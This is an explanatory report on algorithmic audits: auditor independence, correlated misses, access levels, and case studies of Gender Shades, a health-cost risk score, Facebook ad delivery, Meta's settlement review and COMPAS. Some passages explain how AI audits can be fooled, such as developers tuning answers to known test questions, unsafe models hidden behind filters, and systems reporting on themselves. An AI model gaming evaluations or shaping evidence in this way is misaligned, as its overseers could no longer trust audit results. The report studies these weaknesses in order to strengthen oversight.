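# Do algorithmic audits give an independent account of how systems work?

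## The assumption behind algorithmic audits

An algorithmic audit assesses an algorithmic system against stated expectations, to help hold someone to account for what the system does. The system might rank job applicants, flag welfare claims as suspicious, order search results or write answers in a chat window. The expectations might come from a statute, a technical standard or the maker's own sales claims. Journalists, academics, consultants and state inspectors all carry out audits, and policymakers keep finding new uses for them. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* mentions uses in industry codes, conditions for immunity from liability, and regulatory requirements.

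*Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the international Open Government Partnership, examines more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments and sets out the reasoning behind each kind. According to the report, audits vary a good deal but generally rest on the assumption that an inspection will help to produce "an independent account of how algorithmic systems function", including their defects, from bias to programming errors.

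That assumption combines two claims, that the auditor's account does not depend on the system's maker and that it shows what is wrong with the system. Either can be true without the other. A journalist with no ties to a company can test its product with the wrong inputs and find nothing, while an engineer on the company's payroll can find the product's worst fault and tell only the boss. Accountants have worked with this distinction for decades. *Perceptions of Auditor Independence*, a study of British company audits, cites the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo for the point that audits can fail through a lack of technical competence or of independence.

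### Kinds of audit and kinds of auditor

The Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership used "audit" for two different activities. In a technical audit, the auditor tests a particular hypothesis about a system, such as whether it rejects Black applicants more often, by looking at its inputs and outputs. A regulatory audit is a broader inspection for compliance with rules or norms, closer to a financial audit, and inspectors increasingly use it to examine a system's social consequences too.

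Both definitions come from the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), which calls the narrow test a "bias audit" and the broad one a "regulatory inspection". A bias audit needs little or no help from the company, but it cannot give a complete picture, since a system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate in some way that nobody tested. A regulatory inspection could in principle cover the whole system, including the staff and procedures around it, but the inspectors need either the company's cooperation or legal power over the company. In 2020 regulators had no developed method for such inspections.

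The usual terms for who carries out an audit are inconsistent. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field that catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations, classifies audits by the auditor's contractual relationship to the company. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and people with no contractual relationship to the company carry out third-party audits. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) instead uses "third party" for ostensibly independent organisations engaged specifically for the audit, and adds that work by journalists and academics does not conventionally count as auditing. Facebook once engaged a non-profit to assess the human-rights effects of its entry into Myanmar, which is a third-party audit under Raji and colleagues' definition and a second-party audit under the survey's.

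This report distinguishes outside, commissioned and public audits. In an outside audit, the auditors have no contract with the auditee, the company or public body whose system they examine. In a commissioned audit, the auditee chooses or engages a separate organisation or team to do the work, usually for pay. In a public audit, a state body with its own legal powers, such as a court of audit or an ombudsman, inspects the system. By 2021 statutory auditors in Sweden, the Netherlands and France had all examined algorithmic systems, though mostly as one-off exercises. Purely internal reviews matter less here because few people would present them as independent.

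### Two borrowed models

The hope behind auditing draws on two older practices that share a name and not much else.

One model for algorithmic audits is financial auditing. Investors cannot check a company's books themselves, so an accountant does it for them, judging the company's own records against accounting standards. American laws from the Securities Act of 1933 to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 rely on such audits, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* cites both statutes as precedents for compulsory audits of AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes auditing the companies that build the most capable AI systems, draws on the example of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors.

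The other practice is the audit study, a field experiment for detecting discrimination. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces it to economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who used it in the 1970s to measure racial discrimination by landlords. In the version with job applications, researchers write résumés showing equal education and experience, put "Emily" on some and "Lakisha" on others, and assign them to employers at random. If the résumés with "Emily" get more replies, the name is the likely reason. The employers must not know about the test, and the researchers need them only to behave as they normally would.

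Sandvig and colleagues wanted to apply this method to internet platforms, and their opening case shows why. American Airlines owned SABRE, the reservation system through which travel agents booked flights on many airlines. Agents and competitors noticed that the first flight listed was often an American one that was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's staff who arranged this called their work "screen science". Its president, Robert Crandall, testified to Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 a federal regulator ordered that the ranking criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked. The people who understood SABRE best had good reason not to disclose how it worked, and outsiders could see a pattern but not the rule that produced it.

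The paper sets out five ways of auditing a platform:

- A code audit, in which the researcher reads the program.
- A survey of ordinary users, or a collection of their search records.
- A scraping audit, in which a script sends the platform repeated queries.
- A sock puppet audit, in which programs pose as users through fake accounts.
- A crowdsourced audit, in which real people act as the testers.

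Sandvig and colleagues expected little from getting hold of the code. Many engineers build a large algorithm, and its behaviour depends on the data it receives, so the harm may lie in a combination that can't be seen in any single line of code. After Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers still disagreed in public about what that part did. Sandvig and colleagues preferred the crowdsourced design, partly because American computer-crime law at the time posed a greater risk to researchers who used scripts than to those who paid people to click.

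They also saw that an algorithm audit has a different kind of target from a housing audit. The housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered individually. A researcher who audits a search engine is investigating one company, which is likely to fight back.

A financial auditor has the company's records but also a commercial relationship with the company, while a researcher running an audit study has distance from the company but can see only what any customer sees. The 2021 assumption requires an auditor to have both the access and the distance. I think most of the practical difficulty lies in getting both at once.

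### Comfort without knowledge

The accounting scholar Michael Power doubted that even financial audits delivered what people wanted from them. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1997) described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Audits had spread from finance to medicine, technology, teaching and many other areas.

Power's subtitle, "Rituals of Verification", summarises the objection. Outsiders struggle to tell a good audit from a poor one, because a successful audit typically ends with nothing happening. Auditors of large, complicated organisations tend to check the control systems (procedures, records and signatures) instead of the work those systems control. These organisations learn to produce better records and everybody feels reassured, but quite possibly nobody knows any more about the work than before.

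*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) applies to AI Power's idea that auditing is "an active process of making things auditable". For an AI system, this means ensuring that an auditor can access and trace its data, decisions and procedures. Auditors can do little without that access. But a developer can keep immaculate documentation for a model that discriminates, and an auditor who checks the documentation will approve it.

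Maltby's *There is no such thing as audit society* acknowledged the thesis's extraordinary success but rejected its central term, and Power returned to the thesis in a self-critical essay in 2022. An argument about how auditing tends to develop also doesn't prove that any particular audit is empty. It does provide a useful check for each one, which is to ask whether the auditor would have written the same report if the system had been faulty. If so, the report is evidence only that an audit took place.

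### Why a second reviewer should help

Power's view faces a strong and simple argument for independent auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives two reasons to distrust a developer's own evaluations: people in a close team talk themselves out of their doubts, and commercial deadlines press safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. Groupthink can keep reviewers from seeing problems, and deadlines can make them unwilling to report the ones they see.

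The part about seeing has some arithmetic behind it. Suppose a developer misses 20% of the faults in a system, and so does the auditor. If their misses are unrelated, the share that both miss is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the auditor tends to overlook the same things as the developer, the share is larger. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the standard formula for two such events:

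$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the auditee misses a fault, $p_B$ is the probability that the auditor misses it, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two misses. The first term is the probability that both would miss the fault by chance alone. The square-root term is the extra overlap that comes from making the same mistakes. If both probabilities are 0.2, the square root is 0.16, so the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16$\rho$.

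| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the developer's missed faults that the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The auditor is equally skilled in every row. The rows differ only in how much the auditor's mistakes resemble the developer's, and in the bottom row the audit adds nothing.

An auditor whose misses are unrelated to the developer's can therefore be more useful than a more skilled auditor whose misses overlap with the developer's. If the first auditor misses half of all faults, 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, remain undiscovered, which is less than the share left by the much more skilled auditor in the middle row. Hiring more auditors of the same kind does not fix the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that $n$ auditors whose misses all have correlation $\rho$ are equivalent to only $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent ones.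 At a correlation of 0.5, that number stays below two however many auditors are hired.

Some of the correlation comes from contact. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, points out that a checker who reads the builder's code, rationale or tests can pick up the builder's misunderstanding. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) raises a similar worry about auditors who work inside the government agency they review. Organisational distance should reduce this kind of correlation.

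Distance does not remove all of it, though, because some faults are inherently hard to find. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a well-known experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared twenty-seven versions of a program, all written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Similarly, *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. For auditors that are themselves AI models, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence from many pairs of models that errors become more correlated as capability rises. The 4% in the table is therefore best read as a limit that real auditors will rarely reach.

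An auditor must also report the faults it finds. Ghanem and Al-Bander multiply the chance that a reviewer catches a fault by the chance that the reviewer reports it, and count the result as zero if the evidence could not have revealed the fault. In one of their worked cases, a company's internal audit team uses an AI auditor from the same model family as the AI agent under review. The team catches and reports 5.9% of the missed faults that it could in principle see. They chose the inputs to that calculation themselves, including a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, so the 5.9% is an illustration, not a measurement. Multiplying the two chances is still sound, because the public stays uninformed if the auditor either misses a fault or doesn't report it.

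### Five questions about independence

Professional codes treat independence too coarsely, as something an auditor either has or lacks. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection, and found that they differed in scope, in the auditor's independence and privileges, in professional standards, and in what happens after the audit. Independence can be broken into five questions by combining their list with Ghanem and Al-Bander's work on evidence. The answers below are typical, and individual cases differ.

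| Question | Outside audit | Commissioned audit | Public audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays the auditor? | The auditors themselves, or their funders | The auditee | The state |
| Who sets the scope? | The auditor | The auditee, or both by negotiation | The public body, within its mandate |
| Who grants access? | Usually nobody; the auditor uses what the public can reach | The auditee | The law |
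| Who supplies the evidence? | The auditor, or users of the system | Mostly the auditee | Mostly the auditee, under a legal duty |
| Who controls publication? | The auditor | The auditee, or the contract | The public body, within the law |

The familiar worry is that payment compromises an auditor's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that fees never depend on the result, but concedes that this is not enough, because an auditor may still suspect that the next contract depends on it. Financial auditing has a rule of thumb that a client threatens independence once it provides about 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That rule is hard to apply when only a handful of companies build frontier systems. Experimenters have measured how far payment changes findings. Outside auditors also rely on funders, and the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK warn that these funders can steer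 which systems and questions get attention.

Scope means the questions, systems and groups of people that an audit covers, and a narrow scope can undermine an audit even when the auditor is independent. Raji and colleagues report criticism of Twitter and Facebook for promoting work on fairness, which is comparatively easy to measure, while drawing attention away from privacy and misinformation. An auditor could report honestly on the fairness of these companies' systems without addressing the larger problem.

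*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the usual definitions of the kinds of access an auditor can have. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's internal weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes while handling a particular input), and can retrain the model slightly to see whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. Grey-box access is between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding material, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

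Casper and colleagues argue that black-box testing has built-in limits. A modern AI system accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so the auditor has to guess which ones matter. The auditor also cannot tell a safe model from an unsafe one behind a good filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Google took the other side when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code. Google had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the Reddit case lends it some support where code alone is concerned. Google's argument is much weaker against letting auditors run experiments on the model's internals, and researchers have since measured what different levels of access add. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) sensibly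 argues that access has to match the question. For example, having the weights helps an auditor learn whether retraining can remove a chatbot's safeguards.

Independence of evidence is the question people most easily overlook, because they assume generous access settles it. An auditor can read every log a company keeps and still be reading logs that the company edited. Evidence is independent to the degree that the auditee could not have selected or altered what the auditor sees. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade this from 0, where the system under audit reports on itself, to 3, where secure hardware authenticates each record as the system produces it. They grade the whole audit by its weakest part, so an auditor appointed by a regulator still gets a zero if they rely on the auditee's own AI model and on self-reported logs. This rule is harsh, and it suits cases in which someone is seeking a good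 opinion they do not deserve. An honest company's self-reported logs may be accurate, but the auditor has no way to know.

Authentic evidence can still be partial. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a monitoring service that checked 3,413 public web addresses and set aside 82 because its readings might have been incomplete. In 74 of those cases, the reading stopped exactly at the service's size limit. A digital signature on such a record would be genuine but would cover only the first part of the file. For the highest levels of assurance, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes ways to detect what a company has left out, such as sampling logs at random and protecting whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors are already allowed to do.

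The last issue is publication. According to Diakopoulos, an audit produces information, and other people have to act on it before anyone is held to account. A confidential audit may well lead a developer to repair a system, but it gives the public no account of that system. Selective publication can be worse than none if it lets a company use a weak audit to make its product look sound, a practice that critics call audit-washing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, evaluators of AI models generally work under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality terms, and in some cases the public does not learn who the evaluators were.

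## Audits of deployed systems by journalists and academics

Outside auditors have supplied much of the evidence that people can describe an algorithm without its maker's help. They seldom have privileged access, and each of the best-known audits used a method that didn't require it.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of three services, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guessed from a photograph whether a face was male or female. Any customer could send in a picture and get back a label, so the auditors needed nothing from the companies except an ordinary account. Light-skinned people and men dominated the existing test collections, so the auditors gathered photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries and graded each face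 on a scale of skin types that dermatologists use.

"Gender Shades" (2018) tested three commercial services that classify gender from photographs of faces. Overall, the services were wrong between 6% and 12% of the time. None had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but two of the three were wrong about a third of the time for darker-skinned women.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then tested in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) whether naming the companies had changed anything. All three had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Raji and Buolamwini ran the same photographs through the new versions and through the services of Amazon and Kairos, two competitors that *Gender Shades* had not covered.

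| Company | In *Gender Shades*? | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved by 18 to 30 percentage points, while the two it had not named performed roughly as the named ones had at the start. This is weak experimental evidence that naming companies led them to improve, because there were only two comparison companies, the choice of which companies to name was not random, and the named companies knew what kind of test to expect by the second round. Still, it is unlikely that all three were about to fix the same fault anyway.

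IBM's results are a good argument for having outsiders do the measuring. When IBM announced its new version, it reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own similar set of photographs. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. A customer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The two tests were not identical, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that IBM misreported anything.

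These numbers are now out of date. In 2020 IBM left the general facial recognition business and Amazon stopped letting police use its service, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guessed a person's gender. The more lasting effect may have been on official testing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had for years run a regular test of products that match faces to identities. It had the vendors' software and did not depend on them for income. But according to Raji and colleagues, it did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, following *Gender Shades*, and so had overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

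A good outside test can also end up in a company's advertising. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which sells face searches to police. Clearview claimed to be 100% accurate across all demographic groups under a method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union. Its legal troubles were mostly about where it got its photos of faces, which an accuracy test does not assess.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

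American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose which patients get extra help, such as a dedicated nurse or more appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited a widely used score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). They used a large academic hospital's records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, which included the scores, the data that went into them and what happened to the patients afterwards. An auditor with a customer account, like Buolamwini and Gebru, would have had far less data.

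Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and at that threshold Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. If equally sick patients had received equal scores, the share of automatic entrants who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

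The score ranked Black patients below equally sick white patients because it was trained to predict cost. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need, but need is hard to measure and every billing system records cost. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of illness, and the score predicted those lower costs correctly. An auditor who checked only whether the predictions were accurate for both races would have passed the score.

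The maker then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to test a score that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84% on past records. This test shows that a remedy existed but gives little indication of how many hospitals adopted it. Within days of publication, New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm, to demand action.

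This is probably the strongest single case for the assumption behind audits. The auditors were independent of the maker, they found a serious fault and its cause, and the maker confirmed it. They could do this because a customer held the data and let them use it, which most outside auditors cannot count on.

### Who sees a job advert

Facebook's advertising system gave outsiders no such records. An advertiser chooses an eligible audience, and Facebook decides who within it sees the advert by running an automatic auction each time it has a space to fill. The highest bid does not always win, because Facebook also counts its own estimates of how likely people are to respond and how relevant the advert is to the user.

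In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica showed that advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by "ethnic affinity" when targeting ads. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) examined the next stage, ad delivery. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had recently accused Facebook of discrimination at both stages, and Facebook had replied that there was "no evidence" against its delivery system.

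The researchers gathered their evidence as advertisers, spending just over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts. They kept the audience, budget and timing the same and varied one feature at a time. Facebook reported how many men and women each advert had reached, but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. Using North Carolina voter records, which list each voter's race, they uploaded an audience of white voters from one set of media markets and Black voters from another. When Facebook reported that someone in Charlotte had seen the advert, they knew which group that person came from. They repeated the test for the housing adverts with the markets reversed, in case people in Charlotte had different tastes in housing. They could not classify about a tenth of the views, which fell outside the chosen markets.

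Budget alone affected who saw an advert. The same advert reached an audience that was over 55% male on the smallest daily budgets and under 45% male on the largest, probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women and low-budget campaigns lose those auctions. An employer with a small budget could therefore reach a mostly male audience without intending to.

An advert's content had more effect on who saw it. Given the same instructions, Facebook showed a bodybuilding advert to an audience that was over 75% male on average, and a cosmetics advert to an audience that was over 90% female. Changing the picture altered the audience a great deal, while changing the headline or text made little difference.

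Two further tests narrowed down the cause. Ali and colleagues let both adverts run for six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, although users were clicking at about the same rates as before, so their reactions could hardly explain the change. The researchers then used pictures they had made 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but a computer could still read the original image. In a test open to all adult US users, invisible pictures of stereotypically male interest reached an audience that was about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those of stereotypically female interest. Human reactions to a white square could not produce that gap, so Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and steering the adverts accordingly.

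Adverts for real jobs also reached skewed audiences. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of work, each with five different pictures. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. Audiences for housing adverts ranged from 51% to over 72% Black but showed little skew by gender. Since all the job adverts competed for the same people at the same time, rival advertisers could not account for the differences between them. The researchers cautioned that they had measured only their own adverts, not job adverts in general, and that they did not know how the image classifier worked.

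### The settlement and its reviewer

HUD's complaint became a federal case, which Meta (formerly Facebook) settled with the US government in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System to counteract skew in the delivery of housing adverts. Meta promised in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) to extend the system to adverts for jobs and credit. The Justice Department announced that court oversight would last through 27 June 2026.

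The system compares two sets of proportions. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the adverts of any kind that Meta showed to the eligible audience in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the same group's share of the views of this particular advert. Variance is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g}\left|\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\right|$$

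If men and women each make up half of the eligible views but the advert's views are 40% male and 60% female, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. That is the share of views that would have to move from women to men to close the gap. When the system detects a gap, it raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users. Meta does not hold data on its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

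The settlement required Meta to keep variance under 10%, and under 5%, for agreed shares of its housing adverts, and to have an outside reviewer verify compliance. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, the Justice Department consented, and Meta pays for the review, so it is a commissioned audit. The figures below come from Guidehouse's fifth report, *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), and cover housing adverts with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024.

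| Measure | Required share of adverts | Meta's figure | Guidehouse's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% |

The last two columns match because Guidehouse applied the agreed formula to aggregated data that Meta supplied. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. If Meta had miscounted who saw the adverts, Guidehouse would have repeated the miscount and still reported a difference of zero.

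Besides checking arithmetic, Guidehouse created a synthetic set of adverts to test Meta's sampling and its estimates of race. It noted that the results were sensitive to the cut-off Meta used to assign people to a race, and that the calculations left out some views. It concluded that Meta still complied in both cases. But synthetic data can test only the procedure, and Guidehouse did not have access to the detailed records of real adverts.

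### Testing the remedy from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) again bought adverts for their study, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They first read the settlement terms closely and found that Meta could meet them with little benefit to anyone.

The terms count views instead of people. An advert that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The terms also count every advert equally, however many views it gets. In a sample of 32,867 political adverts, which the researchers used as a stand-in for housing, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. A company allowed to miss its target on 19% of adverts could therefore leave most views uncorrected. The researchers had no evidence that Meta was doing this, and Guidehouse had no instruction to look for it.

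Imana and colleagues ran each advert in two copies, one of them labelled as housing. The system switches on when the advertiser applies that label, so comparing the copies isolated the system's effect. They advertised products other than housing because Meta might have rejected an unlabelled housing advert. They tested each of six adverts on three audiences for race and three for gender, for a total of 36 pairs.

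Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 tests without the label and below 10% in all 18 with it. Gender variance needed less correction because it was already under 5% in 15 of its 18 tests. The system therefore did roughly what the settlement required. It also reduced the number of people each advert reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six closer comparisons, the system narrowed the gap between the two groups while both saw less of the advert, which is known as levelling down.

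Meta's system corrected the racial makeup of an advert's audience less for employment and credit than for housing. A hair-product advert reached an audience that was 60–65% Black when it had no label, 43–44% Black when the researchers labelled it as housing, and 55–60% Black when they labelled it as employment or credit. Meta had extended the system to employment and credit voluntarily, without publishing targets, and no reviewer was checking the results in those fields.

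The researchers could not see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the adverts with the system switched on. Adverts tend to look close to a baseline calculated from their own average, so this method makes the system look slightly better than it is. The findings on reach and cost do not depend on the baseline. The result for jobs and credit comes from one advert and three audiences, and should be repeated with more of both.

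A few academics running $20 adverts learned things about reach, cost and employment that the official reviewer could not. Imana and colleagues suggest that reviewers should run test adverts too, and there seems to be no good objection.

They also tried a simpler remedy, splitting the advertiser's budget between groups and running a separate campaign for each. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost less. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, adapted the idea for Google. They worked with a US state agency whose adverts for small-business support had gone disproportionately to people Google labelled as male. Google could not assign a gender to some users, so the researchers gave those users a share of the budget as well, and the skew fell. Here too the auditors had help from a customer, who could share campaign data that outsiders do not normally see.

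Outside tests have also served as legal evidence. The campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook job adverts in Europe in 2023. Dotto reports for CNN that on 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm had reinforced gender stereotypes by mainly showing "typically female professions" to women. The Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira adds that the institute accepted the tests as establishing a presumption of indirect discrimination. Under European equal-treatment law, such a presumption shifts the burden of proof to the company. This helps outside testers, who usually cannot see inside the system, because the company can and must explain it.

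France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). In Washington, the Equal Rights Center is suing Meta over racial skew in adverts for colleges. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Discriminatory College Ads* traces the allegations to a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed the case to continue because the claims are legally sufficient if true, but the court has yet to decide whether they are true.

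### COMPAS and two meanings of fair

Unlike in the advert studies, where people disagreed about what was happening, both sides in the most famous algorithmic audit agreed on the facts but reached opposite verdicts.

COMPAS is a score that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica matched two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, with later arrests. It had obtained the scores from the county sheriff through a public-records request, so Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, had no chance to select the records. ProPublica published its data, so anyone could check the figures.

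| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged as risky among those *not* arrested again (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged among those arrested again (miss rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share arrested again among those flagged (precision) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's article *Machine Bias* focused on the score's errors. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged as risky. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against Black people.

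Northpointe replied that the score was fair because a flag predicted rearrest about equally well for Black and white defendants. Around 60% of flagged defendants in each group were arrested again, so a judge who discounted the flag for Black defendants would be ignoring information about their risk of rearrest.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why both could be right about the numbers. For any group, the four rates in the table obey an identity:

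$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times(1-\text{miss rate})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate. The identity follows from the definitions of its terms. Among people who will be arrested again, the share the score flags is one minus the miss rate. Precision determines how many wrong flags there are for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who will not be arrested again gives the false positive rate.

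Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 40%, and a score has the same precision and the same 60% detection rate in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will be arrested again | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those) | 300 | 240 |
| All flagged, at 60% precision | 500 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Will not be arrested again | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 160/600 = 27% |

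The score is equal across the groups by Northpointe's measure and unequal by ProPublica's. This can happen without anyone having done anything wrong, because Group A has more people to flag and fewer who could be flagged by mistake.

Equalising the false positive rates would involve a trade-off. Suppose the system wrongly flagged another 80 people in group B, raising that group's rate to 40% as well. Precision in group B would then drop to 240 out of 480, or 50%, and a flag would be less likely to be correct there than in group A. The trade-off disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the score makes no mistakes.

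This result does not clear COMPAS, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. In the Broward figures, the Black false positive rate is 1.91 times the white one. Putting ProPublica's counts into the identity splits that ratio into factors of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher detection rate among Black defendants, and 0.85 from the slightly higher precision for them. The base rates account for much of the gap, but COMPAS also flagged 72% of the Black defendants who were arrested again and only 52% of the white ones.

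The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, which are a proxy for crimes much as cost was a proxy for illness. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the flags counted as correct are wrong, and nobody can detect this from the Broward records alone, whichever definition of fairness they use.

ProPublica was about as independent of Northpointe as an auditor can be, but it still had to choose which measure to use. An audit compares a system with stated expectations, and no law or standard had set them in this case. People still cite the audit as settled despite the dispute. In 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?* described it as having revealed systemic racial bias.

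### From a gap to its cause

Black-box tests are good at finding gaps in a system's outputs. How close an auditor can get to the cause depends mostly on how much of the situation they control. Ali and colleagues controlled the pictures, the audience and the timing, so they could attribute the skew to automatic image classification without seeing the code, but they could not say what the classifier had learned or why.

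Audits based only on observation can't establish that an algorithm caused a difference in who sees an advert. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) concludes that algorithmic delivery plays a central role in who sees political adverts, but it also acknowledges that its observational data preclude causal claims about algorithmic bias. The second statement is better supported, because the parties' own choices or competition from other advertisers could have produced some of the same gaps.

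ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, included a regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors. ProPublica reported that Black defendants got higher scores even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. In 2020 Cynthia Rudin and colleagues objected that the regression assumed too simple a relationship between age and the score. Young people score much higher, and the Black defendants were younger on average, so a mistake about age can look like an effect of race. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, kept the formula secret, and Rudin and colleagues considered the secrecy a worse problem than the alleged bias.

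Ferrara (2026) generalises the point in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*. A hiring system may prefer men because it penalises women, or because it rewards a qualification that more men happen to hold, and an auditor who simply compares outcomes cannot tell which. A system might also favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, and an auditor who looks only at totals would miss both effects if they cancelled out. Ferrara proposes testing whether a ranking still depends on gender after accounting for the relevant qualifications. The test doesn't require the scoring formula, but it does require data on the people being ranked, which Obermeyer and colleagues had and most outsiders do not.

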